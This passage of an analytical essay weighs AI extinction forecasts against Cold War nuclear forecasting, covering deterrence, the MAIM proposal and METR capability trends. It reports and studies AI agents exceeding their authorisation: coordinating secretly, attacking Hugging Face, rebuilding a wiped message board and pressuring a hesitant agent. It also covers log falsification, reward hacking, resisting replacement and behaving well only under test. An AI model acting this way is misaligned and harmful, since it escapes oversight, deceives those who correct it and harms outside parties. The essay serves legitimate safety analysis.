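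This is a good objection to confident forecasts of extinction. It is much weaker against Christiano's warning, since people could permanently lose control to AI without everyone being killed. A forecaster's ignorance of war is mainly a reason to be less sure of any estimate, high or low, rather than a reason to favor low ones.

### Who gains from alarm

Marcus also argues that a decade of such warnings has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill everyone. On his account, the people who give the warnings may be sincere even if their employers profit from them.

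Investors may instead be responding to what AI can do. More capable systems attract money and frighten researchers, so alarm and investment would rise together even if neither caused the other. 杨 reports that investors have put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, a company working on AI that improves itself. They may have done so because of the warnings or because the technology looked close to working.

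Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, so a tobacco company's warning that cigarettes caused cancer would have been very credible. A warning from an AI company is less credible, because the ability that makes a model dangerous can also make it valuable. For example, a model that can break into a bank's computers can also help the bank find weaknesses in them.

How much people give up by issuing a warning is a better guide to their sincerity than the warning's tone. The companies gave up little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, since the letter asked a government to help develop tools and did not commit any company to slow down. The leading companies would also find a slowdown easier to accept if it bound everyone, because it could preserve their lead. We would expect these requests from sincere people who cannot safely stop alone, but also from companies that want protection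 from competitors.

Other actions required greater sacrifices. Coxon gave up a job, OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public. Governments can also impose limits that go further than a company wants. In June the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, cutting off customers around the world. An executive who exaggerates the danger to sell products therefore runs a real risk that governments will believe the claims and restrict those products.

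Yet AI companies have not behaved as if they were sure of disaster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until companies agree on safety standards, but OpenAI still planned to build a fully automated AI researcher within two years. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin suggests that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A company may continue because it expects a less careful rival to take its place if it stops, so continuing is only weak evidence that its leaders don't believe their own warnings.

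If money were the main source of alarm, people in the industry should make noticeably different forecasts from outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Those forecasts were mostly about AI's progress and effects on society, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that commercial interests inflate forecasts of progress than against the idea that they inflate estimates of extinction risk.

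The nuclear forecasters had little to sell, but some had political aims. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that the scientists who developed the theory of nuclear winter openly wanted to frighten world leaders out of using nuclear weapons, and that Paul Ehrlich helped organise their campaign. Teller, by contrast, was optimistic about surviving a war fought with a weapon he had helped invent. Wanting to abolish a weapon can bias a scientist as much as wanting to sell a product. The AI companies' financial interests are therefore a reason to check their claims, but not a good reason to think the companies less honest than the nuclear scientists.

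### When serious people worry

AI companies have been rehearsing for the day after a major AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) compares this to thirty years of warnings about cyberattacks. He complains that news media treat the scenario as evidence of a threat and the worry of serious people as a reason for everyone to worry.

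Lawson is right that the scenarios should not be treated as forecasts. A school holds fire drills whether or not a fire is likely. He also points out that scenarios can serve the interests of the people who write them, in this case by persuading Congress to act. One of his examples is a 1996 RAND study with a scenario of devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. He writes that such attacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses in the present war. This is one failed scenario that he chose himself, so it is weak evidence of how often such scenarios fail.

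His complaint about serious people is only partly right. Their worry can be evidence if they know something that others don't. Passengers should take notice if the pilot is worried about the sound of an engine, but not if the pilot is worried about the stock market. Researchers who test unreleased AI models have this kind of special knowledge when they describe what those models do. They have much less of an advantage when they predict how Congress or China will respond.

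A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If researchers are worried because AI agents broke into other companies' computers, a forecaster who already knows about the break-ins should not raise their estimate of the risk much because the researchers are worried. That worry is additional evidence only if the researchers understand the break-ins better than the public does, or have seen others that the companies have not disclosed.

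Unlike Morgenthau's warning, the cyberattack warning has a deadline. According to the October 2026 Axios report that Lawson discusses, the companies expect a major attack within six to twelve months. If none has come by October 2027, people will have good reason to trust the companies' next cyberattack warning less, but much weaker reason to dismiss a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

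## States that can be deterred and AI systems that may not be

Morgenthau may have been wrong about nuclear war because he underrated what held governments back. Historians and strategists usually credit deterrence and the nuclear taboo with that restraint. Both work on people but may not work on an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes.

### How deterrence works

Suppose two countries have nuclear weapons and one considers a surprise attack. If the attack would destroy all of the other side's weapons, the attacker might win without suffering much damage. But if some of those weapons would survive, for example on submarines, the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities. Deterrence therefore requires that each side can retaliate after an attack, that both know this, and that their leaders care whether their countries survive.

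The table gives invented payoffs for the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0 | 0 |
| One side attacks and the victim cannot retaliate | +10 | −100 |
| One side attacks and the victim retaliates | −100 | −100 |

If an attack is worth 10 without retaliation and −100 with it, and the chance of retaliation is q, the attack's expected value is 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. This is negative when q is above about 9%, so even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Once its own cities are gone, the victim gains nothing by retaliating, so an attacker might hope that it wouldn't. But with these payoffs, the attacker would have to be about 91% sure of that for an attack to be worthwhile.

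Leaders who did not care about their country's survival would have no such reason to hold back. Deterrence can also fail when leaders do care but think the other side is about to attack anyway. Waiting is then worth −100 instead of 0, so attacking first is better unless retaliation is certain.

Schelling thought the prospect of retaliation made it unwise for the United States or the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war except in the worst imaginable military emergency, and no such emergency arose. On this account, peace depended partly on deterrence and partly on neither country becoming that desperate.

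### How the taboo grew

Fear of retaliation does less to explain why America didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where its opponents on the battlefield had none. Schelling attributes much of the restraint in such wars to the nuclear taboo, which some American leaders tried hard to weaken.

In February 1953 Secretary of State Dulles told President Eisenhower's National Security Council that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between atomic bombs and other weapons. That October he said the government had to find a way to remove the taboo on using them. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy under which nuclear weapons would be as available in war as other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

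Schelling reads these statements as attempts to change people's minds, and doubts that they reflected a decision to use the weapons. A government cannot end a taboo by announcing that it is over. By September 1964, President Johnson was defending the distinction that Dulles had called false. He said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", that no nation had used one against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling takes this to mean that the years of restraint had become valuable in themselves, so each further year made using the weapons harder to justify.

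The taboo applied to nuclear weapons regardless of how much damage they could do. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Defenders of the taboo argued that if armies could use small nuclear weapons, there would be no natural place to stop. Engineers had also proposed using peaceful nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and opponents feared, for similar reasons, that this would make the bomb seem normal.

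Soviet spending suggests that the restraint was real on both sides. Throughout the 1960s the Soviet government denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. That ability would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear.

This is good evidence that a convention existed, but other things also discouraged the use of nuclear weapons. North Vietnam, for example, was allied with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Schelling did not recall American officials worrying much about setting a precedent during the Korean War, and admitted that nobody knows whether the tradition would have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons there. A convention is easiest to break when it is new, and any convention about what AI systems may do is very new.

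### The AI agents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence about how AI systems behave when nobody is directing them. In the first, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, intending them to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

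Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they joined mainly because they expected it to help the group learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not improve their results.

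The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

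AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them if alert people had not.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. That rate is high, but it was measured under unusual conditions. Anthropic had also found four earlier incidents in which a mistake in the test setup let Claude models connect to the real internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A search that included a review of 9.2 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

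All these incidents fall far short of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been injured, the agents were trying to complete tests, and people could stop them by ending the runs. An AI takeover would require a system to withstand a determined human effort to stop it, and none of these agents did that.

### What might restrain an AI system

To deter an AI system, people would have to threaten something it was trying to keep. A system with a goal has something to lose, because it cannot pursue the goal once people shut it down. But METR found that some agents in the OpenAI incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that several crashed or ended their own runs by doing so. A threat to shut down one agent would do little to deter a group whose members accept such losses.

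The threat must also depend on what the system does. AI companies regularly replace their models, including those that behave well. A system that was trying to avoid replacement, but expected to be replaced however it behaved, would be like a leader who expects to be attacked. With the payoffs in the table, holding back would be worth −100, so resisting would be better unless it was certain to fail. More severe punishment would not help unless it was worse than replacement. Developers would have to make good behaviour worth more to the system, or train one that did not resist being replaced.

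Deterrence also requires that the victim of an attack still be able to retaliate. The nuclear powers put missiles on submarines so that a surprise attack could not disarm them. People might have no comparable reserve against an AI system that had taken control of the networks they needed to fight back.

Even a severe threat cannot deter an attacker whom nobody can identify. Schelling discusses the common view that terrorists cannot be deterred because governments do not know "what they value that we might threaten, or who or where it is". AI agents can present a similar problem. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents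 got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to them on 20 July. If the agents had attacked a government's computers, that government could have blamed and punished the wrong country within those nine days.

Conventions could still restrain an AI system that threats cannot deter. AI models learn from human writing and can describe human rules well, but they do not always follow them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AISI test in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Eisenhower and Dulles, by contrast, denied that the nuclear taboo made sense but continued to observe it.

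The comparison is imperfect because Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it might behave better towards people it recognised as real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem.

Schelling hoped that even terrorists with a nuclear bomb might restrain themselves. Building one would take many specialists months of work in seclusion, and after weeks of argument they might conclude that the bomb was more useful as a threat than as a weapon. Discussion among the OpenAI agents had the opposite effect. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not harm outside systems and paused. Another agent then set it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined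 the attack.

A last safeguard is to require a human decision before harm can happen. Petrov and Arkhipov could object to an attack because the weapons needed people to launch them. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed", although people had made earlier decisions that allowed this, such as running the tests with reduced safeguards. In the AISI incident, the worst attempt failed because the software project required a person's approval. Developers can therefore keep this safeguard if they accept slower, less independent systems.

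Morgenthau and Snow were wrong about nuclear war, but if these restraints fail for AI, the reasons that war did not happen give no reassurance about AI. Mueller's explanation for the peace gives none either, because it depends on the great powers having had little wish to fight another major war, and we cannot infer what an AI system might pursue from what governments wanted in 1960. A sceptic can still suspect that experts habitually overlook whatever will keep people safe, but must then say what experts are overlooking about AI.

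### Locks, training and shutdown

Besides deliberate attack, the nuclear danger included accidents, theft and unauthorised launches, which threats of retaliation do little to prevent. Schelling writes that the United States took until 1961 to learn that warheads needed exceptionally secure custody. If secure custody helped keep the peace, then nuclear war was avoided partly because engineers and officers controlled a dangerous technology, which seems more relevant to AI than deterrence is.

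But an AI system, unlike a locked warhead, may look for a way around its controls. In early July, OpenAI's security repairs incidentally wiped the agents' first message board, and agents set up another within days. One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of such communication in late May, but the people who made the July repairs did not know how significant it was. Controls on AI must therefore work even if the system searches for their weaknesses, and the people in charge must understand what they are seeing.

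AI could also cause a disaster by obeying its users. A government that used AI to attack another country's power grid would have cities and an economy to lose, so deterrence could work on it much as it did in the Cold War. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, however, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI may make such attacks harder to trace. They would rely less on threats to stop terrorists and more on denying them advanced chips and models, as governments have done with enriched uranium. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging about misuse by governments than about loss of control of AI, the subject of many forecasts of human extinction from AI.

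The most hopeful difference is that people can train an AI system and shut it down. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful actions and read its written reasoning for signs of trouble, whereas nobody can recall a missile in flight. After the July incident, OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and began more training to prevent such behaviour. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of the first alert.

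Training can also make a system more dangerous. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to this model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, attacked software projects without authorisation in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Developers can change an AI system's behaviour, but not yet reliably.

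AI systems may also become harder to shut down. The July agents were running in tests, so nobody depended on them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect businesses and armies to hand over decisions to AI in small, sensible steps until switching it off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. A government might then keep running a system it no longer trusted.

### Deterring the developers

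Even if nobody can deter an AI system, governments might deter one another from building a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this its main proposal. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

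Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Every country is in danger if that state loses control of the system, and its rivals are at its mercy if it keeps control, so the rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project first. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Rivals could respond with spying, hidden sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying a data centre, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long.

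To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres. The proposal is modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, since a country with a good enough shield might have attacked without fearing retaliation. The paper also recommends putting data centres far from cities, making clear in advance which actions would lead to which response, and allowing inspections. The standoff is not meant to last for decades.

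The proposal addresses the real danger that governments may knowingly gamble. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought before the first atomic test that a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere was the most anyone should accept.

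But sabotage is a much milder punishment than nuclear retaliation, so it deters only if it is much more likely. Suppose a state values winning the race at +10 and losing its project to sabotage at −5. If q is the chance of sabotage, the expected value of trying is 10 − 15q, which is negative only if q is above two-thirds. In the nuclear example, a 9% chance of retaliation was enough. The threat of wider war would lower the required probability, but it would also make the standoff more dangerous.

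MAIM also differs from nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, because it requires a state to act on its judgment of what a rival's project might become. This makes it closer to a preventive attack on another country's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare MAIM to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran went on enriching uranium. These cases suggest that governments often hesitate to carry out sabotage, and that sabotage may only delay the target's programme.

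*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that this kind of deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good, and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, states would have only the threat of missile strikes left, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper still argues that the idea has some value, because it would discourage a race and slow both sides.

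To sabotage the right project, a state must also know what is happening inside its rivals' laboratories. That could be hard, since OpenAI itself did not know for days what its own agents were doing in the July incident. Inspections would help, but a government could still attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Once a system had escaped human control and copied itself elsewhere, destroying the original data centre might achieve nothing.

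### Damage without an attack

Deterrence and the nuclear taboo both depend on an act everyone can recognise, such as a missile launch. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticise the nuclear analogy in a CISAC article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), arguing that AI harm is unlikely to look like this. They think AI more closely resembles nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. They point to disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race and could do the same for AI.

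If they are right, deterrence would help little, because there would be no single attack to retaliate against. A taboo would also be hard to establish. People can agree that armies must never use a nuclear weapon, but they would find it much harder to agree on which automated decision or fake video is one too many. The gradual handover of power that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would raise the same problem, since each step would look reasonable to the people who took it.

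People may have time to notice gradual harm and change course. The analogy with nuclear winter is also limited. A nuclear winter would begin with a war, so preventing the war would prevent the winter, whereas the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe need no such trigger and have already begun. Those harms are also far smaller than a famine that kills billions. Their article gives good reason to expect AI to cause some damage that the Cold War's restraints would not prevent, but it leaves open whether an AI system could also cause a sudden catastrophe.

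## Nuclear arsenals and growing AI capability

Governments went on building nuclear weapons for forty years after Hiroshima, and made many of them far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. This counts against a possible objection to the nuclear comparison, that the bomb was a fixed danger whereas AI becomes more capable every few months.

### How the arsenals grew

The United States had a handful of atomic bombs at the end of 1945. By 1960 the world had about 20,000 warheads, so the number had doubled roughly every fourteen months. Growth then slowed. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, well above Nye's figure of 50,000. Their updated count for the start of 2026 is 12,187.

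Most of the decline came in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use is rising again. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that it rose by 141 in a year, to 9,745. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber dismantled ones.

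The area that a nuclear bomb flattens grows more slowly than its explosive yield. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961 was nearly 4,000 times as powerful but would have flattened only about 250 times the area, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield.

Warheads later became smaller, partly because accurate missiles made huge explosions unnecessary. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists the warheads on Russia's long-range missiles at roughly 100 to 800 kilotons, or about seven to fifty times the Hiroshima yield. Some of these missiles can carry ten warheads. Ten 500-kiloton warheads would flatten about twice the area of a single five-megaton bomb, though the total energy is the same. The number of warheads or megatons is therefore only a rough guide to the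 damage a war would do.

The number of warheads is a poor guide to whether there will be a war. The Cuban missile crisis came when the world had fewer than 40,000 warheads. In 1986, when it had the most, Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing how to reduce them. A 1962 New Left Review article on accidental war had predicted that the risk would grow with the arsenals, which was a reasonable guess at the time. But a larger arsenal is also harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so its growth could make retaliation more certain and an attack less tempting.

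The nuclear danger was fixed only in the narrower sense that a warhead cannot act on its own, copy itself or help design its successor. Physicists also understood its blast early on, though nobody seriously studied the effect of smoke on the climate until the 1980s. The claim that a warhead cannot act on its own may need qualifying, since SIPRI describes growing uncertainty about how far governments are building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons.

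### The doctor and the rising dose

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

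The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill. If a danger begins at an unknown threshold, a careful person will warn before anyone reaches it, and the early warnings will usually look like false alarms. Alexander thinks critics made the patient's mistake about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. They argued that people had worried about smaller models too, and that those had turned out to be harmless.

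The safe doses are still evidence. Suppose the patient will take ten doses, each 100 mg larger than the last. The doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that none is lethal and a 90% chance that at least one is, with each dose equally likely to be the first lethal one.

| Safe doses so far | Chance that the next dose kills | Chance that any remaining dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% |
| 5 | 16% | 82% |
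| 8 | 32% | 64% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

After each safe dose, the doctor should think it less likely that the drug is dangerous at all, but worry more about the next dose. A patient who looks only at the falling total risk will take the last dose when the risk from a single dose is highest.

The table also depends on the doctor's starting 10%. A sceptic who began 95% sure that no dose was lethal would think, after nine safe doses, that the last had only a 0.5% chance of killing. Alexander's argument shows that the doctor can be wrong several times and still be reasonable, but not that the doctor is right about the drug.

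Alexander limits the argument to risks that rise with time. An old leader becomes more likely to die each year, and a drug becomes more likely to be toxic at each higher dose. But a party does not necessarily become more likely to set up a dictatorship at every election, so the argument does not apply to a pundit who keeps predicting one. Alexander compares AI to the drug, because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists.

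That prediction has already partly come true, since AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. However, AI can become powerful without becoming uncontrollable. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but nobody has shown that every sufficiently capable AI would escape human control.

Cold War risk resembled the election example more than the drug example. The number of nuclear-armed states rose from one to nine and the arsenals grew for decades, but the risk of war probably fell after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened leaders and led them to set up a hotline. Alexander's argument could excuse a warning in 1950 of a small but growing risk, but not Snow's prediction that war was certain by a set deadline.

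### When the yearly risk doubles

Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1% this year and doubles every year. It reaches 1.6% in the fifth year, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those five years is about 3%. If those years pass safely, the annual risks over the next five are 3.2%, 6.4%, 12.8%, 25.6% and 51.2%, and the chance of a catastrophe in that period is about 71%.

Five safe years would do almost nothing to reveal this, because they have a 97% chance of happening even on this theory.

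But the alarming figure of 71% depends on the assumption that the doubling continues.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Chance of catastrophe in years 1–5 | Chance in years 6–10, if the first five are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3% | 71% |
| Doubles every two years | 1% | 6% |
| Doubles until year 5, then stays at 1.6% | 3% | 8% |
| Doubles until year 5, then halves every year | 3% | 1.5% |

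Three of the four rows are identical for the first five years, so forecasters could not use any record from those years to distinguish them. The doubling also has to stop, because the risk would exceed 100% by the eleventh year. To choose between the rows, a forecaster needs a reason to expect whatever drives the risk to keep growing or to level off.

The same reasoning applies to a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, such as Hubinger's. If the forecaster thinks the risk is the same every year, five safe years should reduce the estimate for the rest of the decade to about 5%. If they think it doubles every year, nearly all the risk falls in the second half of the decade, and the estimate should still be about 9.7%. Forecasters should state their assumption in advance, because otherwise they can wait until the safe years have passed and then say the risk is rising.

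### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two.

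The length of tasks that AI models can do has doubled about four times as fast as the number of warheads did between 1945 and 1960. The comparison is loose because the thousandth warhead was much like the first, whereas a model that can do longer tasks can do things earlier models could not.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than twenty.

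Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to the original guess, although METR had added harder tasks by then. Even people who know the measure well can struggle to tell how much one new result should change their expectations.

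A longer horizon does not mean that a model can do every job of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a newcomer to a project could finish in two hours, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

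In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a constant doubling time could hide changes in how fast the underlying ability is improving.

Models do much worse in everyday work than in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to expect AI to take over most office work next year. It is less reassuring about hacking,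 where, as in METR's tests, a program can often check whether an attempt has worked.

Unlike nuclear warheads, AI can help to build better versions of itself. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check this conclusion properly, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

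Progress could still level off. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers need computer chips to run experiments, so a shortage could hold them back however many AI assistants they have. The doubling of speed so far suggests that this limit is not yet severe, but it could become so.

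### Capability and hazard

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. That likelihood depends on what AI systems can do, whether they or their users try to do harm, and whether anyone can stop them. Capability could grow tenfold a year while better training made harmful attempts rarer and better security made them less likely to succeed.

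Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and growing capability alone would double it every year. The chance of catastrophe within ten years would then be 72%. If improvements in security, safety research and regulation remove a quarter of the risk each year, the yearly risk grows by half each year instead of doubling, and the ten-year chance is about 11%. If they remove half, the yearly risk stays at 0.1% and the ten-year chance is about 1%.

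The nuclear record gives some reason to expect such improvements, since governments added locks, hotlines and treaties while their arsenals were growing, though they had decades to do it. METR's results give a reason to worry that safety work will lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. If AI speeds up the coding that makes models stronger more than the judgment needed to test them, capability will grow faster than the means of controlling it.

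### Whether the warning can be proved wrong

A sceptic may object that a warning about a threshold that is always just ahead can never be refuted, because each time a more capable model does no great harm, the person giving the warning can say that the next one might. In Landau-Taylor's history in Palladium, nuclear fears shifted in a similar way, from the explosions to fallout and then to nuclear winter.

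Scientists do discover new dangers, so changing the feared mechanism isn't always an evasion. It is one when people abandon a mechanism and remain exactly as worried as before. The doctor in the example said the danger lay somewhere in ten doses, so ten safe doses would refute that belief. If the doctor then moved the threshold to 2,000 mg, the patient could fairly ask for new evidence.

People who warn about AI can make their forecasts testable in the same way, by naming the abilities they expect to be dangerous and describing what should happen when models acquire them. At METR's current rate, the time horizon will double ten times in three years, so a forecaster who expects serious trouble within that range will learn whether the forecast was right sooner than Russell's readers did.

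Several developments would be better evidence than another year without a catastrophe.

| Subject | Should lower the estimate | Should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI completes | Growth slows for a year or more despite heavy spending | Growth continues and spreads to work that needs judgment |
| AI's help in building new AI | A shortage of chips or ideas stops the acceleration | Each generation speeds up research more than the last |
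| Unauthorised actions | They become rarer as models become more capable | They become more common, more ambitious or harder to detect |
| Cyberattacks by AI | Defenders using AI stop a growing share | Attacks succeed even against well-defended systems |
| Regulation | Governments can verify and enforce limits on dangerous models | Companies drop safeguards to keep up with competitors |

Reports of fewer unauthorised actions in tests need particular care, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Suppose testers would see a fall in 80% of cases where models had become safer and in 20% of cases where they had not. A fall would then have a likelihood ratio of four, which is fairly strong evidence that the models had become safer. If models' ability to recognise tests raised the 20% to 60%, the ratio would be only about 1.3.
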